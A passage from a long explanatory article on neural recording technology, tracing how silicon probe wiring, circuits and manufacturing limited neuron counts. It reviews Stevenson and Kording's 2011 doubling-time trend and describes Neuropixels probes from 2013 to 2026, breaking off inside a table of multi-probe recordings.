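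Finer lines would have helped a lot, as the last row of the table shows, but they bring crosstalk, the leakage of signal from one conductor to its neighbour. Pérez-Prieto and Delgado-Restituto (2021), in *Recording Strategies for High Channel Count, Densely Spaced Microelectrode Arrays*, explain that crosstalk grows as the lines get closer together, and put the acceptable limit at 1% of the signal. At 1%, a spike of 500 microvolts produces a false spike of 5 microvolts on the next channel, too small to distinguish from background noise. At 10%, the false spike would be 50 microvolts, and a sorting program could mistake it for another neuron. Small sites make crosstalk worse because they have higher impedance, or resistance to alternating current. In one set of simulations, crosstalk exceeded 1% once the impedance rose above about 1.7 million ohms.

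### Cables, connectors and weight

Wise and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the leads outside the probe were perhaps the hardest problem with implanted arrays. Soldering a separate wire to each conductor requires large metal pads at the back of the probe, and more than a few wires make a thick, stiff bundle. The brain moves slightly inside the skull, so the bundle drags the probe through the tissue.

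The Michigan group responded by making a silicon ribbon cable, about 4 micrometres thick, in one piece with the probe. The ribbon is roughly 100 times more flexible than a single gold wire 25 micrometres across. It can still break if stretched or sharply twisted, and lengths above a few centimetres are impractical. A 16-channel ribbon was 200 micrometres wide, and at that density a 512-channel ribbon would be 6.4 millimetres wide.

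The signals then pass through a connector fixed to the skull and into a headstage, a small unit of electronics on the animal's head. Each channel needs its own amplifier. A freely moving animal, unlike an anaesthetised one, has to carry all of this. A mouse weighs about 25 grams, so even a few grams on its head are a heavy load.

Berenyi et al. (2014) recorded from 512 sites using two passive probes, each with eight shanks and 32 sites per shank. A light headstage combined the signals so that fewer wires had to leave the animal, and small rodents could still move freely. But each shank still needed 32 conductors, one for each site.

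### Circuits on the silicon

A silicon probe is made of the same material as a computer chip, so engineers can in principle build circuits into it. Wise, Angell and Starr sketched a probe with its own amplifiers in 1970. *A Low-Capacitance Multielectrode Probe for Use in Extracellular Neurophysiology* (Wise and Angell, 1975) described a probe with a transistor at the start of each channel, which cut the impedance from millions of ohms to less than 500. The lower impedance protects a weak signal from interference on its way out of the probe, but it doesn't reduce the number of wires.

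The Michigan group built its active probes with CMOS, the standard process for making integrated circuits. Each probe had 64 sites, and switches let the experimenter choose any eight to record. The probe amplified those eight signals and multiplexed them, sending a brief sample of each in turn down a single wire, and a computer then separated them. Spikes contain frequencies up to about 10,000 cycles a second, so the probe had to sample each signal at least 20,000 times a second, or 160,000 times a second for all eight. Including power and control lines, the probe needed only five to seven leads. Interference was a risk because the timing pulses were 5 volts and the smallest spikes were about 20 microvolts, 250,000 times smaller. In a test in a guinea pig's brain, noise still stayed below 9 microvolts with the pulses running.

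This did not remove the limit on the shank. In the 2004 version, one amplifier took up 0.08 square millimetres and the full circuit took up 4.3, while a shank 70 micrometres wide and 10 millimetres long has a face of 0.7 square millimetres. The circuits therefore had to go on the wider base of the probe, and every site still needed a conductor up to the base. The base had to stay within about a millimetre of the brain's surface for the probe to move freely with the brain. Most of the probes that Michigan had distributed by then were passive.

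NeuroProbes, a project partly funded by the European Union, put switches on the shank itself. Imec, a Belgian research centre for microelectronics, coordinated it and worked closely with the University of Freiburg. *The NeuroProbes project* (Neves, Torfs and colleagues, 2008) set out the plan to build probes with a very large number of sites and select among them electronically.

Suppose a shank has eight output lines running along its whole length, plus five lines for power and control. A switch beside each site can connect that site to an output line. The shank then needs 13 conductors whether it has 50 sites or 188. At a pitch of 5 micrometres, they take up 65 micrometres of width, while 188 separate conductors would take up 940.

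Seidl, Herwik and colleagues (2011), in *CMOS-Based High-Density Silicon Microprobe Arrays for Electronic Depth Control*, built a single-shank probe with 188 sites in this way. They recorded from all of them in anaesthetised rats, and the switches added negligible noise. The partners called the technique electronic depth control because it replaced the screw of a microdrive. Nanowerk (2010) explained that moving one electrode on an ordinary probe toward a neuron also moves the others. With switches, an experimenter can choose the best site for each channel separately without moving the probe.

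Without multiplexing, a channel can carry only one site's signal at a time, and the multi-shank combs that the partners tested in animals had 32 output channels. The partners had overcome the limit on sites, but the number of neurons they could record at once still depended on the number of channels.

### Why the workshops fell behind

The Michigan group built its 2004 circuits with features of 3 micrometres, when commercial chips had features of 0.18 micrometres. Features 17 times finer allow, very roughly, 280 times as many digital switches in the same area, though amplifiers shrink much less because small transistors are noisier. Wise had written in 1998 that industry could make far finer conductors than his laboratory did.

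University groups could not simply pay a modern chip factory to make their probes. Such a factory costs billions of dollars and recovers the money by making very large numbers of identical chips. Michigan's 6,000 probes came in more than 150 designs, or about 40 probes per design, and each new design requires new masks. Tim Harris, a physicist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, says in the Simons Foundation's *Coming Soon* that the big manufacturers mostly have no interest in making a few chips for neuroscientists. In his view, the probes on sale when he arrived at Janelia in 2008 were still crude products of Michigan's "antique fabrication capabilities".

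That is a little unfair to Michigan, which had worked out most of the principles, but he was right about the equipment. *Two-Dimensional Multi-Channel Neural Probes With Electronic Depth Control* (Torfs, Aarts and colleagues, 2011) describes how the NeuroProbes partners got around part of the problem. They had their circuits made in a commercial CMOS process with 0.5-micrometre features, then shaped the shanks and added the electrode metal themselves. This gave them better transistors than a university workshop could make, though not the finest available. To put hundreds of amplified channels on a probe, someone would have to pay a factory to develop a process for it, as four research funders did with imec in 2013 for the probe that became Neuropixels.

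## The seven-year doubling reported in 2011

Stevenson and Kording published their survey two years before the four funders went to imec, so it covers only instruments that came before Neuropixels. In the first half of the four-page paper, they measured how fast the number of simultaneously recorded neurons had grown, and in the second they asked which analysis methods benefit from the extra neurons.

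### Fifty-six studies and a straight line

They searched the literature since the 1950s for the studies that had recorded the most neurons at once, and chose 56. They plotted the number of neurons in each study against its year of publication. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the points lay roughly along a straight line, which indicates exponential growth. The chart's label, as reprinted in IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2019), gives the doubling time as 7.4 ± 0.4 years. Doubling every 7.4 years gives 108-fold growth over fifty years, while doubling every 7.8 years, the slow end of the range, gives 85-fold growth.

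Stevenson and Kording compared this trend to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Neuron counts grew far more slowly. Over fifteen years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows about 181-fold, while one that doubles every 7.4 years grows about fourfold. Musacchio, in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, stresses that Stevenson and Kording presented the trend as an empirical regularity that depended on continued invention, not as a law of nature.

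### How much the choice of studies matters

A doubling time calculated from only two or three studies depends heavily on which studies are chosen. Nicolelis and colleagues recorded up to 100 neurons at once in rats in 1997 and 247 in a macaque in 2003, which gives a doubling time of 4.6 years. But Wilson and McNaughton had already recorded as many as 148 in rats in 1993, and starting from that study instead gives a doubling time of 13.5 years. A sample of 56 studies reduces the effect of any single study, but it can't remove a bias shared by the whole sample.

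The most obvious bias is that Stevenson and Kording looked for high counts, so their line describes the most ambitious recordings rather than ordinary practice. According to The Scientist's *new and old techniques in modern neuroscience*, experimenters normally recorded two cells at once around 1988. Buzsáki recorded from 16 sites that year, which he calls the largest recording in a rat until then. IEEE Spectrum's *Eavesdropping on the Brain With 10,000 Electrodes* puts the best probes of 2010 at roughly 100 neurons, fewer than half the number Nicolelis and colleagues had reached seven years earlier. Many laboratories were still recording one neuron at a time. A random sample of papers from each decade would almost certainly have produced a flatter line, because nearly everyone in the 1950s recorded one neuron or a few, so there were hardly any unusually high counts to pick out.

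Records also rise when more people try to set them. Suppose that the counts from comparable recordings form a bell curve on the logarithmic axis, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The best of 10 recordings will then be about 1.5 doublings above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. As the field grows from 10 recordings to 1,000, the record rises by 1.7 doublings, more than tripling, even if nobody has improved an electrode. That is a quarter of the 6.8 doublings that the fitted line shows over fifty years. I have no measured figure for the real spread.

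The running list that Stevenson Lab has kept since then may lean further toward record-setting studies, because the lab asks readers to email it about any that are missing. Researchers who have just set a record are more likely to write in than those who recorded only a few neurons.

The line also combines data from different animals and preparations. Between the two Nicolelis recordings, the laboratory went from 48 wires in a rat to as many as 704 in a monkey. Part of the increase therefore came from choosing an animal that could carry more hardware, and a single line for all species can't separate this from better instruments. It also isn't entirely clear which methods the sample covers. Musacchio describes it as including optical techniques, while Urai and colleagues plot the same points as electrical recordings.

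Studies may also differ in what they count as a neuron. One laboratory may accept only well-isolated single units, while another includes clusters that probably mix two cells. Counting 50% more units in the same data moves a laboratory's point up by 0.58 of a doubling, equivalent to 4.3 years of progress on the fitted line.

If laboratories counted neurons equally generously in every decade, the whole line would be too high but its slope would be right. Only a drift in standards would change the doubling time. If, by the end, laboratories counted twice as many neurons as the early ones would have counted in the same data, real growth over fifty years would be 54-fold instead of 108-fold, and the doubling time would be 8.7 years. Adding the hypothetical record effect described above would reduce growth to about 17-fold and lengthen the doubling time to about 12 years. These effects can't easily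 account for all the growth, but ± 0.4 years is far too narrow a margin for how fast the instruments improved. Later estimates also vary, and xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) suggests a doubling time of perhaps 3.5 years for electrodes.

### A thousand neurons within fifteen years

Stevenson and Kording attribute the growth to several improvements that reinforced one another. Musacchio lists better electrode fabrication, automated silicon processing, denser wiring, and better hardware for acquiring, storing and transferring data. Storage mattered because 100 channels sampled 20,000 times a second, at two bytes a sample, produce 14.4 gigabytes an hour, far more than a laboratory computer of the 1980s could hold.

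Rey and colleagues attribute most of the growth to the electrodes, in particular tetrodes and polytrodes (silicon probes with one or more columns of recording sites). They add that spike-sorting software had not improved as much. This agrees with Buzsáki's 2004 estimate that an electrode could detect about ten times as many neurons as the sorting methods of the time could separate.

If the trend continued, Stevenson and Kording expected physiologists to be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within fifteen years. Fifteen years is about two doublings, so the forecast implies a starting count of about 250:

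250 × 2^(15/7.4) ≈ 250 × 4.08 ≈ 1,020

With a doubling time of 7.8 years the result is about 950, and with 7.0 it is about 1,100, so the uncertainty in the fit hardly affects a forecast this short. The starting count matters more. A line that passes through 250 in 2011 reaches a single neuron in about 1952, which fits the experiments of that time, but it runs well below several of the best recordings in between:

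| Year | Recording | Most neurons at once | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Wilson and McNaughton, rats | 148 | 46 |
| 1997 | Nicolelis and colleagues, rats | 100 | 67 |
| 2003 | Nicolelis and colleagues, macaques | 247 | 118 |

This is expected, because a fitted line passes through the middle of its points, even when all of them are high counts. But it makes the forecast cautious. Starting the same doubling from the 2003 count of 247 neurons would have given a forecast of 1,000 by 2018 instead of 2026.

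The authors thought 1,000 was feasible with existing methods. They pointed to microwire arrays and to the rapid development of calcium imaging, in which a microscope picks up light from a dye or protein that changes brightness when calcium flows into a firing neuron. Musacchio concludes that the forecast has largely held.

Stevenson and Kording also conceded that the growth could run into physical limits. Electrodes displace tissue. The dyes and proteins used for imaging can be toxic to cells, and they fade under the microscope's light. Spike sorting gets harder, and space in and around the brain is limited. If the trend continued, recordings would cover all of the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain after 28.6 more doublings, or a little over 210 years. Stevenson and Kording acknowledged that this sounds absurd, but noted that similar extrapolations in computing once did too. The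 comparison is weak because engineers can shrink a transistor without harming anything around it, while an electrode has to share space with the cells it records.

Later that year, Kording (2011) argued in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* that molecular biology might advance even faster than computers had and provide new alternatives to electrodes and microscopes for getting data out of the brain. He thought the bottleneck would eventually shift from obtaining data to interpreting it.

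### Predicting one neuron from the others

Stevenson and Kording addressed that problem of interpretation in the second half of their paper. They tested how well different models could predict a neuron's spikes, and whether recording more neurons improved the predictions.

The traditional models treat each neuron independently. A neuron in motor cortex might fire 20 times a second when a monkey reaches to the left and 5 times a second when it reaches to the right. This relationship between firing and an outside variable is the neuron's tuning curve. A model based on this curve predicts the neuron's firing from the direction of the reach alone, so recording a hundred neighbours does not change the prediction.

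Other models include interactions, so the activity of the other recorded neurons also contributes to the prediction. In 2012 Stevenson, London and colleagues, in *Functional Connectivity and Tuning Curves in Populations of Simultaneously Recorded Neurons*, used a model of this kind, which one can write as

λᵢ = exp(bᵢ + kᵢ·x + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ nⱼ)

Here λᵢ is the predicted firing rate of neuron i, bᵢ sets its baseline, x stands for outside variables such as reach direction, and kᵢ describes how the neuron responds to them. The last term adds up the activity nⱼ of every other recorded neuron, each multiplied by its own weight wᵢⱼ. If one of those neurons has a weight of 0.3 and fires one extra spike, the predicted rate is multiplied by e^0.3, or about 1.35, for instance rising from 10 to 13.5 spikes a second.

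Stevenson and colleagues explain that a large weight may reflect input that both neurons receive from elsewhere, rather than a connection between them, because experimenters record hardly any of the cells that send signals to a given neuron. The neighbour still helps the prediction in that case, because its activity reflects shared influences, such as the animal's engagement with its task, that the direction of the reach doesn't capture.

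### What a logarithmic return means

In data from motor and visual cortex, the accuracy of the interaction models in the 2011 paper rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons:

A(N) = a + b × log₂ N

Each doubling of N adds b to the accuracy, so going from 25 neurons to 50 improves the predictions as much as going from 200 to 400. The gain from one more neuron is roughly proportional to 1/N, so the 1,000th neuron helps about a hundredth as much as the 10th.

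If the number of recorded neurons doubles every 7.4 years and each doubling adds b to prediction accuracy, accuracy rises by b every 7.4 years. Exponential growth in recording would then bring only linear progress in prediction. The forecast growth from 250 neurons to 1,000 is two doublings, so it would raise accuracy by 2b.

Those steps also require more computation as the number of neurons grows. A model in which every neuron can influence every other has N(N − 1) weights, so 250 neurons require 62,250 weights and 1,000 neurons require 999,000. Musacchio notes that Stevenson and Kording also discussed a third approach, which assumes that a few hidden factors drive the whole population. Linking 1,000 neurons to 10 such factors takes only about 10,000 weights.

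The authors warned that they had found the logarithmic rise in accuracy while recording only a tiny share of the relevant neurons. Once experimenters record most of a neuron's inputs, recording more neurons should add little, and accuracy should level off. The rate of improvement also depends on how strongly the neurons' activity is correlated and how far apart they are. The logarithmic trend can't continue indefinitely, because a logarithm rises without limit and accuracy has a maximum.

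The 2012 follow-up already showed signs of levelling off. Stevenson and colleagues assembled ten datasets, each with at least 30 simultaneously recorded neurons, from six brain areas and four species. In most of them, accuracy rose along a hyperbola toward a maximum. For a model that uses only the other neurons, such a curve has the form

A(N) = A_max × N / (N + K)

where K is the number of neurons at which accuracy reaches half its maximum. This sounds like a different result from the one in 2011, but the two curves are hard to tell apart in small recordings. The table uses an invented K of 30:

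| Neurons | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % of maximum | 25 | 40 | 57 | 73 | 84 | 91 |
| Gain from the last doubling | – | 15 | 17 | 16 | 11 | 7 |

Between 10 and 80 neurons, each doubling adds about the same amount, as it would on a logarithmic curve. The gains clearly shrink only beyond 80. An analyst with data from a few dozen neurons could easily fit either a logarithmic curve or one with shrinking gains, and the two would give very different forecasts for 1,000 neurons.

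In most of the datasets, a model that predicted a neuron's spikes from 10 to 30 other neurons, with no information about the stimulus or movement, did better than the tuning curve. Including interactions between neurons helped less when Stevenson and colleagues used the spikes to infer which of eight reach targets or visual stimuli the animal had been given. It improved accuracy by 4.8% to 10.3% in the four datasets they tested.

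The hippocampus was an exception, with prediction accuracy rising roughly in a straight line as neurons were added. Predicting a cell's activity from the other neurons alone was no more accurate than predicting it from a map of the places where the cell fires. Stevenson and colleagues suggest this may be because hippocampal neurons are only weakly correlated with one another. Electrode spacing is probably not the main reason. The hippocampal electrodes were 20 micrometres apart, compared with the 400 typical of the cortical arrays, but recordings from visual cortex with sites 50 micrometres apart still followed the hyperbola.

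## Neuropixels and other dense probes, 2013 to 2026

In 2013 most neuroscientists who used electrode probes had probes with 16 to 64 recording sites. A few laboratories could record hundreds of neurons at once, but the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) describes those experiments as costly and technically difficult. Tim Harris, at HHMI's Janelia campus, wanted a probe that could record at hundreds of sites and that ordinary laboratories could afford.

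### One design for every laboratory

Semiconductor engineers told Harris that such a probe was feasible. Developing it would cost about $5 million, and he expected a government agency to find that too risky for a single device, so he went to private funders. In mid-2013 HHMI formed a consortium with the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle and University College London. Two British charities, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, funded University College London's share. HHMI gives the total as $5.5 million, while the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Neuropixels silicon probes* gives €5 million.

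Imec agreed to design and make the probes. It doesn't normally manufacture on an industrial scale, but it had commercial-grade equipment and would take small orders. Its process produced features of 130 nanometres, about 23 times smaller than the 3-micrometre features of the Michigan circuits of 2004. Harris said this was some way behind the leading edge of chip-making, but far beyond what a research laboratory could do itself.

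The consortium put all its money into a single design, whereas the Michigan group had made more than 150, so every laboratory that bought the consortium's probe benefited from the same development work. According to the Simons Foundation's *A New Era in Neural Recording* (2021), a probe cost about $1,400. At that price, imec would have to sell about 3,900 probes to take in as much as the funders spent on the design, so the grants did much to keep the price down.

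The consortium also decided against licensing the probe to a commercial vendor. This made the probe cheaper, but buyers got less technical support than with most commercial equipment. Harris worried that the arrangement might collapse, but users helped each other in an online chat group that had about 750 members by 2021.

Imec (2017) reported that research centres were testing more than 400 prototypes by November 2017. Imec began selling the probes a year later, and by 2021 it had shipped thousands to more than 450 laboratories. In 2026, Nick Steinmetz, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington who helped develop several versions, estimated the number of laboratories at about 1,000.

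### Where the wires went

The shank of the 2017 probe is 10 millimetres long, 70 micrometres wide and 20 micrometres thick. It is slightly wider and thicker than a typical Michigan shank of 2004, but it has 960 sites instead of eight or so. The sites are 12-micrometre squares arranged in a four-column checkerboard. The shank's cross-section is 1,400 square micrometres, or about 3.6 square micrometres for each of its 384 channels, compared with 112 on the Michigan shank.

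The 960 sites share 384 wires up the shank. Each wire serves two or three sites at different depths, with a switch under each site, and an experimenter normally reads only one site per wire at a time.

By the formula for passive probes, fitting 384 wires in a shank 70 micrometres wide requires a pitch of 0.18 micrometres with one layer, or 0.73 with four. A separate wire for each of the 960 sites would require a pitch of 0.29 micrometres even with four layers. Switches allowed the probe to use 384 wires instead of 960, much as they had reduced the number of wires in the NeuroProbes project, but the combs from that project had only 32 output channels. Finer manufacturing made twelve times as many channels possible.

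Switches can add noise, so Jun and colleagues compared the probe with a test version that had none, and found no loss of performance. They also tried putting a small amplifier under every site. In the cortex, the ratio of spike size to noise was 8.95 with the amplifiers and 8.78 without, a difference well within measurement error. The amplifiers also made the probe more sensitive to light, which is a problem in experiments that shine light into the brain while recording, and the consortium left them out.

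Raducanu, Yazicioglu and colleagues (2017), in *Time Multiplexed Active Neural Probe with 1356 Parallel Recording Sites*, kept the amplifiers and used them to get around the limit on wires. They multiplexed the signals on the shank so that all 1,356 electrodes can record at once, though only half of them, 678, can do so at high performance. The shank is 100 micrometres wide and 50 thick, a cross-section of 5,000 square micrometres. With every electrode in use, that is about 3.7 square micrometres per channel, almost the same as Neuropixels, so the design fits more channels on one shank but doesn't displace less tissue for each.

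In a Neuropixels probe, the 384 wires end in the base, a piece of the same chip measuring 6 by 9 millimetres that stays outside the brain. Circuits there amplify each signal, filter it and turn it into numbers. They sample the spikes 30,000 times a second and record each sample as a 10-bit number, which gives

384 × 30,000 × 10 ≈ 115 million bits a second

for the whole probe. All of this travels down one thin cable. Because the signals leave the base as digits, interference along the cable is much less of a danger than it would be for spikes of a few dozen microvolts.

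Ten bits can represent only 1,024 levels of voltage, which is too few for spikes and slow brain waves together. If those levels covered the 12.5-millivolt input range of the later 2.0 probe, each step would be 12 microvolts, more than twice the 5 microvolts of noise that Jun and colleagues measured. They therefore amplified and digitised the slow waves separately, at 2,500 samples a second. The 2.0 probe uses 14 bits, which makes each step about 0.8 microvolts, and can send spikes and slow waves as one signal.

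Matteo Carandini, a neuroscientist at University College London who worked on the probes, told the Simons Foundation that Neuropixels had freed researchers from "the tyranny of cables". This is true outside the brain, where one cable replaced a bundle of hundreds of wires and the whole probe weighed about a quarter of a gram. But every channel still needs its own wire inside the shank, and the number of channels has stayed at 384 through several later versions.

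### Hundreds of neurons from one shank

The recordings of 206 neurons with one probe and 741 with two were individual examples, so Jun and colleagues also collected 15 recordings from 13 mice in several laboratories. The probes isolated 20 to 200 neurons in each brain structure they crossed, with an average of 79. Since one probe can cross three or more structures, it normally recorded a few hundred neurons in total.

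Silicon probes had recorded this many neurons before. Jun and colleagues cite an earlier recording of more than 300, but it took 16 shanks and bulky external electronics. It averaged about 19 neurons per shank, roughly a tenth of what the single Neuropixels shank isolated. Yield also varies between probes with the same number of channels. The two probes that recorded 741 neurons averaged about 370 each, nearly twice the 206 in the other example. One of the two passed through sensory cortex, hippocampus and thalamus, and the other through motor cortex and the striatum, a deeper region involved in movement.

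Both examples came from mice with their heads fixed in place. In a rat moving freely around a box, a probe recorded 127 neurons 49 days after surgery. Twenty-two were grid cells, which fire when the rat is at regularly spaced points across the floor. John O'Keefe, who shared the 2014 Nobel prize for discovering place cells, said in imec's announcement that his laboratory used to implant several sets of tetrodes to collect enough of these cells, but could record twice as many with one Neuropixels probe along the same region.

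Jun and colleagues saw no decline in spiking over eight weeks in 14 rats with probes in the prefrontal cortex. Another probe recorded more than 100 neurons in a mouse for over 150 days. But a steady amount of spiking doesn't show that the spikes come from the same cells throughout.

The probes also produced far more data. At 115 million bits a second, the spike signals alone fill about 52 gigabytes an hour. *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes* (Steinmetz, Koch and colleagues, 2018) discusses how to process the data and how to work out which part of the brain each site was in. The problem of locating sites hardly arises with one electrode in one region, but when a shank crosses several regions, the experimenter has to find where along it the boundaries fall.

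### Four shanks and a lighter load

An implant must weigh less than about 3 grams and stand less than about 2 centimetres high for a mouse to carry it without trouble. The first Neuropixels probes were close to these limits but could still hinder a mouse's movement. *Neuropixels 2.0* (Steinmetz, Aydin and colleagues, 2021) described a successor about a third of the size. Two of the new probes and their shared headstage together weigh about 1.1 grams.

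One version has four shanks, 250 micrometres apart, with 1,280 sites on each. Two such probes have 10,240 sites, but an experimenter can read only 384 on each probe at once, or 768 in all. The experimenter can now spread a probe's 384 sites over its four shanks to cover a patch about 750 micrometres wide and 720 deep, which suits a layered structure better than a single line of sites does. For the paper's recording from 6,144 sites in a freely moving mouse, the experimenters read 768 sites at a time in eight steps, changing the switches between steps.

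The main improvement in the 2.0 probe was its ability to follow the same neurons for longer. The brain tends to slide along the shank, so Steinmetz and colleagues placed the sites closer together and in straight columns, which lets software follow a neuron from one site to the next. The new probe did not have more channels, but it made using two probes practical on an animal as small as a mouse.

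To check that a unit was the same neuron on different days, Steinmetz and colleagues showed mice 112 pictures. Neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex respond differently to such a set, so each neuron's pattern of responses works like a fingerprint. The software hadn't used these responses to match the units, so they provided an independent test of the matches. The researchers estimated that the software had matched 93% of the well-isolated units correctly over gaps of up to 16 days, and 85% over three to nine weeks.

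These percentages exclude the units that were not active and well isolated in both sessions, about a quarter of the total, and those that did not respond distinctively to pictures. In one of the three mice, nearly all the tracked units disappeared between recordings, perhaps because the probe had moved sideways. Loren Frank, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco who was developing a rival type of electrode, told the Simons Foundation that he doubted the software could handle neurons that go silent for a while and then start firing again.

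Twenty of the 21 implants in rats and mice at six laboratories worked until the experimenters chose to stop, and the longest-lasting was still recording after 309 days. Seven of the eight probes that had a special holder for removal came out in working order and could be implanted again.

### Two sites on one wire

Steinmetz and colleagues also tried to get past 384 by connecting two distant sites to each channel at the same time. The channel then carries the average of the two signals. A neuron near one site isn't usually near the other, so averaging halves its spike. The noise falls too, but by less. If N₁ and N₂ are the noise at the two sites, and N_e is the noise from the electronics, the combined noise is

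N_c = √(N_e² + (N₁/2)² + (N₂/2)²)

If the sites are equally noisy and the electronics add no noise, the noise falls to N₁/√2, or about 71% of its former level. The spike falls to 50%, so the signal-to-noise ratio should fall to about 71% of its former value. In practice it fell to 63.5%.

To tell which of the two sites a spike came from, the designers scrambled the wiring of the second set of sites. A neuron's spikes register on a compact group of neighbouring sites, so assigning them to the wrong set makes them appear scattered along the shank. This test identified the right set for 393 of 394 neurons.

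The method worked, but it found fewer neurons than reading one set of sites alone. In three recordings, the experimenters isolated 394 neurons in total when they read the two sets one after the other, an average of 197 per set. When they read both sets together, they isolated 139, about 30% fewer than that average, because the weaker spikes were lost in the noise. Steinmetz and colleagues recommend the method only for neurons with strong spikes that lie along a longer stretch of brain.

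### Reaching deep into a monkey's brain

A 10-millimetre shank can pass through most of a mouse's brain but reaches only the upper part of a macaque's. It is also too thin to push easily through a monkey's dura. Researchers could record deeper with probes that had up to 64 channels, but these were thick, for example 380 micrometres in diameter. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) describes the 45-millimetre probe that Eric Trautmann, Janis Hesse and colleagues developed to replace them. Janelia's *New Neuropixels probes can record activity in large brains* (2023) also mentions a 25-millimetre version.

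Imec's lithography could cover at most 22 by 24 millimetres in one exposure, but the primate probe is 54 millimetres long, including its base. Imec therefore exposed it in four sections that overlapped slightly so that the wires would join up. The wires came out 24% to 54% narrower in the overlaps, because those parts were exposed twice, but they didn't break.

The extra length brought back part of the wiring problem. A longer wire has more resistance, which adds noise, and it runs beside its neighbours over a greater distance, which adds crosstalk. The designers made the 384 wires wider and spaced them further apart, so they had to widen the shank to 125 micrometres. They also made it 90 micrometres thick so that it could pierce the dura. Its cross-section is about eight times that of the rodent probe, but a tenth that of a probe 380 micrometres across.

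Trautmann and colleagues report typical yields of 200 to 450 neurons from 384 channels in the cortex. One recording in the visual cortex isolated 446. In another session they recorded 3,029 neurons, but from five sets of sites that they read in separate blocks of trials. They reused each probe in the same location for up to 23 sessions without a clear decline in yield.

According to Janelia, researchers studying large animals had previously recorded dozens of neurons with bigger and more invasive probes. Nicolelis and colleagues recorded 247 neurons in 2003, but only after major surgery to implant fixed microwires. With the new probe, an experimenter can record a similar or larger number in a single insertion, including in parts of the brain that the 10-millimetre shank can't reach. Trautmann and colleagues estimate that one of their two-hour recordings, in face-responsive areas of the cortex,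 would have taken about two years with single tungsten electrodes.

### Smaller sites, and light on the shank

The next two versions kept the same shank length. In *Ultra-high-density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings*, Ye, Shelton and colleagues (2025) asked how many neurons earlier probes had missed in the tissue right beside them. Their probe, Neuropixels Ultra, has much smaller sites packed much more closely. It more than doubled the number of neurons recorded in the mouse visual cortex.

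Some spikes are detectable over only a very small area, so they can fall between the sites of an ordinary probe or appear on too few to separate one neuron from another. UW Medicine's *Probe powerfully records neural circuits during behavior* explains that small sites are noisier, but that Ultra more than makes up for the noise by sampling about ten times as many sites.

Ultra records more neurons from a given piece of tissue than the older probes, but it covers a shorter stretch of the brain. The older probes are therefore still better for recording from cortex, hippocampus and thalamus together. In 2021, Harris described Ultra as a tool for finding the best spacing between recording sites and said there was no plan to sell it.

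The close spacing also helped to identify cells. Ye and colleagues could tell spikes recorded at a neuron's cell body from those recorded at its axon, the long fibre that carries its spikes to other cells, because the two kinds of signal spread over areas of different sizes. They could tell three genetically defined types of cortical neuron from one another with about 80% accuracy, and from other neurons with about 85%. Most recordings provide only spike times for each unit, so even an imperfect guess at its cell type adds a lot of information.

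Neuropixels Opto lets experimenters identify cells more directly. The Allen Institute announced it in June 2026, when the paper came out in *Nature Methods*. The probe has the same 70-micrometre width and 960 sites as the first one, plus 28 light-emitting points along the shank. It is used with optogenetics, in which experimenters genetically alter chosen neurons so that they make a light-sensitive protein. A pulse of light then makes those neurons fire or silences them, depending on the protein.

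Earlier devices of this kind often had tiny lamps on the shank, which can heat and damage the tissue when they produce a lot of light. The Transmitter's *‘Perturb and record’ optogenetics probe aims precision spotlight at brain structures* explains that Opto instead guides light down the shank from a laser outside the brain. If only one type of cell makes the light-sensitive protein, an experimenter can identify those cells by flashing the light and seeing which units respond immediately. The developers identified 294 cells this way in three deep structures of the mouse brain. When they switched on one emitter at a time in the visual cortex, they saw activity only in a small region around it.

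Opto lets experimenters change the activity of some neurons and see how the others respond, which is impossible with passive recording alone. It doesn't increase the number of neurons they can record. Carandini said his team was working on adding more emitters.

### In the operating theatre

Surgeons sometimes record from single neurons in a patient's brain, for example to find the right spot for an electrode that treats a movement disorder. They usually use metal microelectrodes, which pick up one neuron at a time. In *Large-scale neural recordings with single neuron resolution using Neuropixels probes* (2022), Angelique Paulk, Sydney Cash and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital tried Neuropixels probes during operations for movement disorders and operations to remove brain tissue because of tumours or epilepsy.

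The researchers attempted recordings in nine patients aged 34 to 75, all of whom already needed surgery. The surgeon cut a small slit in the pia, the thin membrane on the brain's surface, and the team then lowered the probe through it. Mass General reports that three of the nine attempts succeeded. The researchers also described the failures, which was useful for other surgical teams because the probe's shank, about 24 micrometres thick, had been designed for mice.

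A scientist who had recorded from speech areas with these probes wrote in The Transmitter that longer, less fragile ones could reach deep structures, record for longer and perhaps help to monitor epilepsy. *High-Density Multi-Depth Human Recordings Using 45 mm Long Neuropixels Probes* (Brown and colleagues, January 2026) reports the first use in people of the 45-millimetre probe, originally built for monkeys. The study aimed to establish that surgeons can use it safely during an operation. The longer shank reaches several depths at once, from the layers of the cortex to structures far below. The probe still has 384 channels, so the gain is mainly in where surgeons can record.

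### Several probes at once

Each probe has 384 channels, so the most obvious way to record more neurons is to insert more probes. One of the cards that receive data from Neuropixels 2.0 can serve eight probes, and a computer can take at least two cards. Sixteen probes would have 6,144 channels and, at about 23 megabytes per second each, would write about 1.3 terabytes to disk every hour.

The table compares recordings for which experimenters reported the number of both probes and neurons. The last column shows the number of neurons divided by the total number of available channels.

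| Recording | Probes | Channels | Neurons | Neurons per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues, mouse | 1 | 384 | 206 | 0.54 |
| Jun and colleagues, mouse | 2 | 768 | 741 | 0.96 |
| Trautmann and colleagues, visual cortex | 1 | 384 | 446 | 1.16 |
| Trautmann and colleagues, face areas | 2 | 768 | 622 | 0.81 |
| Trautmann and colleagues, motor areas | 3 | 1,152 | 673 | 0.58 |
| Trautmann and colleagues, motor areas | 6 | 2,304 | 1,012 | 0.44 |
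| Trautmann and colleagues, motor areas | 7 | 2,688 | 783 | 0.29 |

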